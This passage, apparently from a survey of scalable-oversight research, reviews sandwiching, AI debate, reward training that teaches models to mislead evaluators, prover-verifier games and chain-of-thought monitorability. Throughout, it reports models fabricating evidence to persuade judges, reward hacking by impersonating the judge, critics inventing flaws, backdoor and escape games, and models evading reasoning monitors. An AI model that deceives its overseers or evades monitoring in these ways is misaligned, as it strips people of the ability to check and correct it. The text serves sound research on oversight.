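In all of these experiments, somebody could tell whether the final answer was right. Experts knew the law, readers knew the books, and contractors knew where they had hidden the bugs. Sandwiching needs such people, so it can test whether assistance brings a non-expert closer to an expert, but not whether it works on actions that no expert can judge. If a method worked in many subjects and for people at many levels of skill, that would be a reason to expect it to keep working a little beyond the best experts, though this would still be an extrapolation.

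The answer key also lets researchers try several forms of assistance, keep the one that scores best, and find out when it stops working, as Jain and colleagues did with their practised raters. Anthropic told participants the correct answer after each question, so they could see which strategies were succeeding. People overseeing a system that no expert can check would have to choose a method in advance and would get no warning when it stopped working.

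Experts make mistakes too. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. If the researchers had treated those ratings as correct, they would have counted each of these real errors as one that CriticGPT had invented. As models become more capable than the experts who write the reference answers, it becomes harder to tell whether an assistant that disagrees with those answers is right.

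The models' errors in these experiments were also mostly accidental, such as incorrectly recalled facts and contradictions. Nobody had trained the models to convince the person judging to accept false answers. Jain and colleagues expect realistic experiments to become harder to run as expert labels become harder to collect. They think there may already be no good way to get such labels for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

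## Experiments with debates before human and model judges

In a debate experiment, one system deliberately argues for a wrong answer and another argues against it, so the judge's score depends on how well the judge resists a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

### What a debate has to beat

Most experiments use questions with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers assign an answer to each debater, let them exchange short arguments for a few rounds, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. To imitate a judge who is weaker than the systems she oversees, they either show a text only to the debaters or use a less capable model as the judge.

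The usual control is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who can't tell when it is right would score 50 percent, however often she believes it. This makes consultancy fairly easy for debate to beat. *Open consultancy* is harder to beat, because the adviser argues for the answer it chooses, and a judge who always defers does as well as the adviser would alone. In a third control, the judge sees only the question and the candidate answers. If she does as well there as she does with a debate, the debate didn't help her.

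### Stories that the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about stories that Anthropic also used in its sandwiching experiment. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the story when the debaters were skilled humans, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced them.

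Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found that judges' accuracy improved with model debaters. Each debater could read and quote from a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). A program marked quotations that exactly matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. A debate lasted three rounds and could not exceed 900 words. GPT-4 Turbo played both debaters, and for each turn a second model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

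| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89% |

The last human figure comes from earlier research, and Khan and colleagues expected it to be too low for the questions they selected. Even so, people who read only a debate did nearly as well as people who read the story.

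The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters were, which they measured by win rate so that they didn't need to know the correct answers. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Debaters won more often when they were arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. This supports the original proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for stories with a quotation checker.

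The result for consultants is partly due to a judge that accepted their claims too readily. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. They also trained the debaters against copies of themselves, again with the story hidden from the judge. Debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

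### A missing text and a missing skill

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient but poor substitute for having debaters who are more capable than the judge. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a tenant may keep a dog, but she hasn't seen the lease. If one debater quotes a clause forbidding pets, and a program confirms that the quotation is genuine, she knows the answer and the reason for it. Now suppose she has the whole lease and has to decide whether a court would enforce that clause. Quoting it doesn't help, because she doesn't know tenancy law. A debater would have to teach her some of it, or find something she can check that depends on it.

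The quotation checker also does part of the judging by confirming that quoted words appear in the text, so a debater can't invent evidence. If a genuine quotation is misleading, the opponent can quote the surrounding text. No comparable tool can confirm that an argument about tenancy law is sound. A judge who has read the decisive passage also usually understands why the answer is right. Experiments with hidden text therefore mostly measure how well debaters find and deliver evidence, and provide little information about actions that a person can evaluate but not understand.

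Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in both information and capability, using weaker models as judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, though the judge did better still when it answered alone with the text. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

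Kenton and colleagues suggest that the result may have been weak partly because their models were unusually bad judges. Developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. Later studies with newer models make this explanation more plausible, but they don't remove the difference between the two gaps.

The same study also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training the adviser on those verdicts would reinforce its existing mistakes. In *open debate*, a second model argued against the first model's choice. Compared with open consultancy, the judge did slightly worse when the first model was right and much better when it was wrong.

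### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19 claims, a harder case than debates about an unfamiliar story because judges may already favour one answer. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The debaters cited sources, and the judges could question the debaters.

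Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 percent before a debate to 70.1 percent afterwards, while with a consultant it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for judges who accepted the consensus and for those who didn't. The paper also reports a 15.2-point advantage of debate over consultancy for judges who accepted the consensus, but this is partly because consultancy made them considerably less accurate.

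In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often talked judges out of the right answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, and only 49 percent of these judges were still right at the end. Consultants who argued for the truth did better, correcting 75 percent of the judges who had started out wrong. That advantage was too small to protect judges from a consultant who was wrong half the time.

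That advantage may be smaller for AI systems than for people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had less of an advantage over false ones when language models did the arguing than when humans did. When listeners were unsure, models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims. Listeners who were already confident in the truth resisted falsehoods better, but 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Unlike debates, these conversations had no opponent to expose a lie. The worse people are at detecting lies by themselves, the more a debate depends on the opponent's skill.

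*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent study with human judges. It had 507 participants, and no text was hidden from the judges. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each topic, about half the participants started with a false general belief. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

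Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, a statistically significant improvement, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy. But the debate group happened to start below 50 percent, so judges who ignored the arguments and guessed would also have improved. Of the 92 people in that group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and guessing could fairly easily produce 53 correct answers. The result is stronger evidence that debate can lead people to abandon false beliefs than that it makes their judgments reliable.

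Combining several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence helped more, raising the groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. An overseer could therefore act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts would be wrong.

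Debate had no consistent effect on the accuracy of model judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Persuasive wrong arguments can lower accuracy more when a judge already knows most of the answers than when it is mostly guessing, but this can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at the same level.

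### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate improves the accuracy of verdicts used as training rewards when the judge can see everything. A stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argues for it. A second copy of that model acts as critic and may agree or disagree. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The control is open consultancy, so no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong.

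Accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 70 percent of the proposed solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 70 percent accurate. The researchers instead used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. That judge would get only 41 out of 100.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved by the judge alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
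|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 65% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain in the pairings where the researchers tried it.

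The puzzles show how a critic can help a judge check an answer that the judge could rarely find itself. In each puzzle, taken from the ARC-AGI-2 test, a solver has to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, rarely found the rule by itself. But when a critic pointed out a grid that contradicted a proposed rule, the judge could apply the rule to that grid and see the mismatch. Quotations help a judge who cannot see the story in a similar way, but here the judge also had to do some reasoning to benefit.

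Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no gain. The presence of a critic seems to have led the gpt-oss judge to do less checking of its own. It did so in only 16 to 31 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 67 to 82 percent when there was no critic.

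In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Most oversight proposals rely on this advantage of evaluation over generation, and it was present even where debate did not help.

When the method worked, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. A separate judge is worth having only if the critic might be dishonest, and this experiment didn't reward the critic for misleading anyone. The study also had only five pairings, and both conditions failed together, so it can't show which condition matters more.

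Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the opening critique reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A developer using debate to label answers could save computation by stopping after the opening critique.

### How success falls as the gap grows

The judges in those pairings were only moderately weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the difference grows. They had models of varying ability play four games in which one side oversees the other:

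- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and voting.
- **Debate:** a judge picks the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- **Backdoor Code:** an attacker hides malicious behaviour in a program that still passes its tests, and a reviewer looks for it.
- **Wargames:** an AI system in a role-play tries to escape from a company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

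They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. If the attacker's rating exceeds the overseer's by d points, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). The overseer's chance of winning is 50 percent if the ratings are equal and about 9 percent if the attacker is 400 points ahead. They then compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure general ability using people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

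In Debate, judges with more general ability did better, but debaters with more general ability were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than reviewers. Stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but they weren't better at hiding one.

Engels and colleagues also modelled *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose overseers have a 600-point advantage in some game against attackers of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. Against an attacker 400 points more capable, the overseer is still 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91 percent of the time, so both win with probability 0.91²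 ≈ 83 percent. With four smaller steps, the probability that every overseer wins falls to 80 percent, because each extra step adds a chance of failure.

For the real games, estimated success rates were low even with the best number of steps. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded in an estimated 9.4 percent of Wargames, 10.0 percent of Backdoor Code and 13.5 percent of Mafia. The estimate for Debate was 51.7 percent, but a judge guessing at random would succeed 50 percent of the time.

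These numbers are poor forecasts of real oversight. The attackers deceived because the researchers told them to, not because they had learned to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The nested model also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. The more lasting result is a way to compare oversight methods by how fast each side improves as models become more capable. A method that works today will fail later if those gains help the attacker more than the overseer.

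### Debaters who learn what convinces the judge

Most of these experiments used debaters that weren't trained to win. The group Arcadia Alignment tried a less demanding substitute for training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, about 52,500 texts in all. The researchers could then imitate a solver or a critic under pressure to win by selecting the texts that a weak judge scored highest.

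Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge liked best yielded programs that were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic largely removed this problem, but choosing the critique most damaging to the solver instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. The main tests used only 28 questions, and the researchers say that stronger pressure on the solver might reveal a benefit from training the critic too.

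In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both solver and critic on competition mathematics. A weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, decided who won. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

When the solver trained without a critic, it soon began to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call *reward hacking*. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy. Its best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without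 a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the 2 extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them in some way. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions wasn't enough. It earned points only when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

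With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver rebut the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Training could therefore improve the solver's answers even while the critic was making false claims. But a better average doesn't help much when a developer wants to know whether one particular answer is right, because the developer has to rely on a judge that the critic has learned to mislead.

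In another test of whether truth has an advantage, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

### What the experiments share with the theorems

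The theorem by Irving and colleagues describes optimal play, and no experiment has come close to that. Most debaters only followed instructions. Khan and colleagues got a little closer by choosing the best of 16 drafts, and the training at Google DeepMind got closest. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different stages of that training and found that neither seemed to improve much after about the first 40 percent. They saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared. But two players can stop improving long before they play perfectly, especially when they share a network and one of them has a word limit.

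The theorems also require a judge who is reliable on small questions. The quotation checker came closest to guaranteeing this. Where judges had to reason for themselves, some checked the critic's objection, while others repeated it or gave in to confident language. Most studies scored only the final verdict, so when a debate failed, it was often unclear whether the debaters had missed the decisive point or the judge had misjudged it. These are very different failures under the theorems.

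Of the assumptions behind debate, researchers have done the least to test OpenAI's hope that decomposition would narrow disputes to claims simple enough to judge directly. Anthropic dropped decomposition from the design it described in 2023, in which the judge read the whole exchange and didn't have to focus on a single disputed point. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take an enormous amount of work to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible. The later experiments described here use much the same design. Their debates last a few rounds, and nobody has to split a claim into parts and let one part decide the outcome.

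In the mathematics experiment, finding a false step didn't settle the debate, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end with the right number. A judge who accepted the critic's objection might still have to solve the problem herself. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, the proponent lost as soon as the judge found one false claim.

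This may be why extra rounds helped so little in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. We have less reason to expect a rebuttal to help if it only adds another argument about the same question instead of moving to a smaller one. The short debates also left little room for the obfuscated arguments that human players discovered at OpenAI, so these results don't show whether model debaters would use them.

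A closer test would need a question too large for the judge to settle from a single critique, and rules that force the debaters to divide it into smaller ones. Researchers would also have to measure how often the judge answers the smallest questions correctly when asked them separately. If she was reliable on those and still accepted false answers to the large question, the errors would come from the debaters or from how they divided it.

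## Experiments in training a model to pass the evaluation

Most of the experiments so far measured how well people or weaker models judge outputs from a model that was not trained to pass their evaluation. When developers train a model with the judge's verdicts as rewards, its outputs change, and the evaluation can become less reliable even if the judge is as careful as before.

Suppose a reviewer rejects nine out of ten faulty programs. The ones she misses all fail only on very large inputs, which she never tries. Training rewards every program she accepts. This mostly teaches the model to write correct programs for problems it can solve, but for problems it can't solve, it earns a reward only when its program fails solely on very large inputs, so it learns to write more programs like that. Eventually she may accept nearly all its faulty programs, even though she reviews them the same way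 as before. Her 10 percent false acceptance rate depended on the kinds of faults the untrained model produced, so it no longer applies once training changes them.

Rejecting good work does less damage than accepting bad work. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false rejection only withholds a reward, while a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

### Higher approval without better answers

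Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators and a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes, perhaps a fifth of the time they would need to read it all. In the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run the model's program on their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which and had no AI assistant.

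For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

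| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

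Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the second reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Less effort can't explain it either, because evaluators spent about as long on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for its programs.

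Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs became more tangled and had fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, typically three to five, and some faulty programs passed them all.

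When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the errors in the reward had caused the model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than chance. Success at detecting deliberately trained deception may therefore not carry over to deception that nobody intended.

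The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits made the evaluators easier to fool. The mathematics training at Google DeepMind later showed the same pattern with an AI judge, but adding a critic largely prevented it. So the damage is not inevitable, but we can't infer from results with an AI judge how much a critic would have helped Wen and colleagues' human evaluators.

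### Training solutions that a weaker reader can check

Outputs can also become harder to check even when the reward contains no errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers, which neither encouraged nor discouraged clear solutions. The model's accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

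To reward clarity, the researchers adapted the interactive proof into a training game with repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. As the *helpful* prover, it does best by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the *sneaky* prover, it does best by writing incorrect solutions that convince it.
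3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the game starts again.

The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn to resist them. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier accepts every helpful solution and no sneaky solution can fool it. Training neural networks doesn't guarantee that they will reach this equilibrium.

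In practice, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only on final answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest, but didn't test, that the tax might be smaller if one model solved the problem freely and a second rewrote the solution for readers.

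The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Most of the reported results come from a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

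This method requires problems with known answers, because each role's reward depends on whether an answer is right. Developers could train a model on such problems and hope that it also writes checkable solutions to problems without known answers. The study used only one set of fairly easy problems, so it did not test whether this happens.

### Following an argument and finding its error

The sneaky prover's early incorrect solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones were mostly sound, with a single subtler flaw, such as a sentence wrongly turned into an equation. For example, if Ann has 12 marbles, 4 more than Ben, a solution might give Ben 16 and then do the remaining arithmetic correctly. A hurried reader could follow every line and think she understood the answer. Contractors seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this comes from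 a pilot study with design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if readers would spot any errors in it. In everyday use, the word often means only that a text is easy to follow. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the model's arguments on a reading task more legible in the everyday sense, but people accepted more wrong answers and were fully confident in more of them. Training made the model's programs harder to follow, and people accepted more wrong programs too.

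A reader's feeling of having understood an output is therefore poor evidence that it is correct, because a false argument from a model trained to sound convincing can produce the same feeling as a sound one. A better test would be to give similar readers wrong outputs from a model trained to fool them, such as a sneaky prover, and count how many of those outputs they reject.

Even a fully checkable solution may not show how the model arrived at it. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But if an AI system proposes a change to a company's servers, a reviewer may also need to know what goal the system is pursuing, and a justification written afterwards could leave that out.

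### What debaters learn by winning

Debate also puts pressure on a persuasive model, through an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a way to train debaters without an answer key. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end, recorded the judge's confidence in that debater, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence.

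Training raised the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves from 31 to 67 percent. It also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, even though the debaters had learned only from the judge's verdicts. Similar training for a single adviser raised the share of cases in which it persuaded the judge from 36 to 50 percent, but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the hidden story. The adviser quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The researchers then tested both with another AI judge that neither had trained against. Debaters who did well with the first judge also did well with the second, with a correlation of 0.98. For advisers the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the first judge.

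The opponent's rebuttals seem to have mattered little. Judges were right 68 percent of the time with one adviser, 75 percent when they read independent arguments for both answers, and 77 percent in a debate. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two. Seeing evidence for both answers therefore explains most of debate's advantage here. Irving and colleagues had hoped that rebuttals would matter more, but these debaters had only 8 billion parameters and may have been too weak to refute each other well.

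### Rewarding critics only for real flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger training effort on mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with an answer key. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as sound (1), sound apart from small gaps (0.5), or fatally flawed (0). Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.

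If the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if it invented the flaws. So the researchers trained a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier, so they may overstate the improvement.

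Li and colleagues describe this as a debate-like protocol, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Unlike in a true debate, the second critic isn't trying to defeat the first, and its standards come from mathematicians' ratings.

The model that writes the proofs also assesses its own work. Its reward gives 76 percent of the weight to the proof's score and 24 percent to an accurate self-assessment. If the assessment is well argued, the formula gives these rewards:

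| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 1.00 |
| Small gaps | Small gaps | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Sound | 0 |
| Sound | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |

A model that has written a bad proof gets a higher reward for admitting it if the verifier also notices the flaw. If the verifier misses the flaw, admitting it puts the model in the last row and calling the proof sound puts it in the first, so honesty lowers its reward by 0.24. The formula rewards the model for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

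The verifier therefore has to improve along with the prover. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to throw out invented flaws. If no real flaw remained, they labelled the proof sound. They left out unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts.

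Mathematicians who graded the final proofs found few signs of such a blind spot. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Each proof of a solved problem had passed 64 automatic checks, and when the system failed, it usually found real problems in its own proof. This is good evidence that training against a checked critic can produce correct work instead of convincing mistakes. However, as in the sandwiching experiments, the test depended on experts who could judge the work themselves.

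### Whether models' reasoning stays readable

Overseers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that this way of monitoring models might be fragile. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that their warning was justified.

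The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model. In a safety overview, OpenAI added that models of this class could evade its monitors when researchers told them to. It had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A model can thus become harder to monitor while behaving better in tests. Other models have the problem too. In tests described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several of the properties monitors rely on were weakening.

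Some of the reasoning is strange. Bronson Schoen, who reads the reasoning of advanced models as part of his job at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that words such as "illusions" and "vantage" became far more common during training. He estimated that they had roughly their normal meaning a third of the time and were too vague to interpret the rest of the time, according to Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand").

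*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) offers the explanation that when training rewards only correct answers, any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward, however odd its language. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training sets no limit on how far a model can drift from human language, while training on written examples does. They then trained three small models both ways on grade-school mathematics and tested how easy the reasoning was to follow by having other models guess each answer from part of it. Two of the models became harder to follow when trained on answers alone. The third showed almost no drift, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and didn't need to find a new way of reasoning.

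They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore reduce performance. The proof supports this less strongly than it seems to, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and always gave the right answer would have infinite drift, because it would never give the wrong answers that people sometimes give.

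Among existing models, more accurate ones tend to write reasoning that helps weaker models less, but the connection is weak. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models the opening parts of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and checked whether the weaker models could reach the right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped was −0.39. The most accurate model, whose reasoning was concise, ranked second to last for helpfulness, but another of the most accurate, whose reasoning was long and repetitive, ranked first. Leaving out steps saves computation, but a weaker reader may need them.

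A model's written reasoning may reveal less in future, even if it stays readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes in model design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could improve the second. Neither ability directly measures monitorability, but a model with both could leave the important part of its reasoning out of what it writes.

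Developers could reward reasoning that looks clear and harmless to a reader, but this would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with reasoning as the rewarded output. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own final output, without involving a reader. The method improved all three models it was tested on, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one trained to evade a monitor. If it also works on the largest models, overseers could better predict a model's actions, but they would still have to judge whether the model should take them.

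## Mathematical proofs certified before anyone understood them

The clearest real case of people accepting an AI system's work before anyone understood it comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

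The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and the points where it is zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these points except −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part ½. Alpöge's proof also covers a family of related functions, a result known as the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

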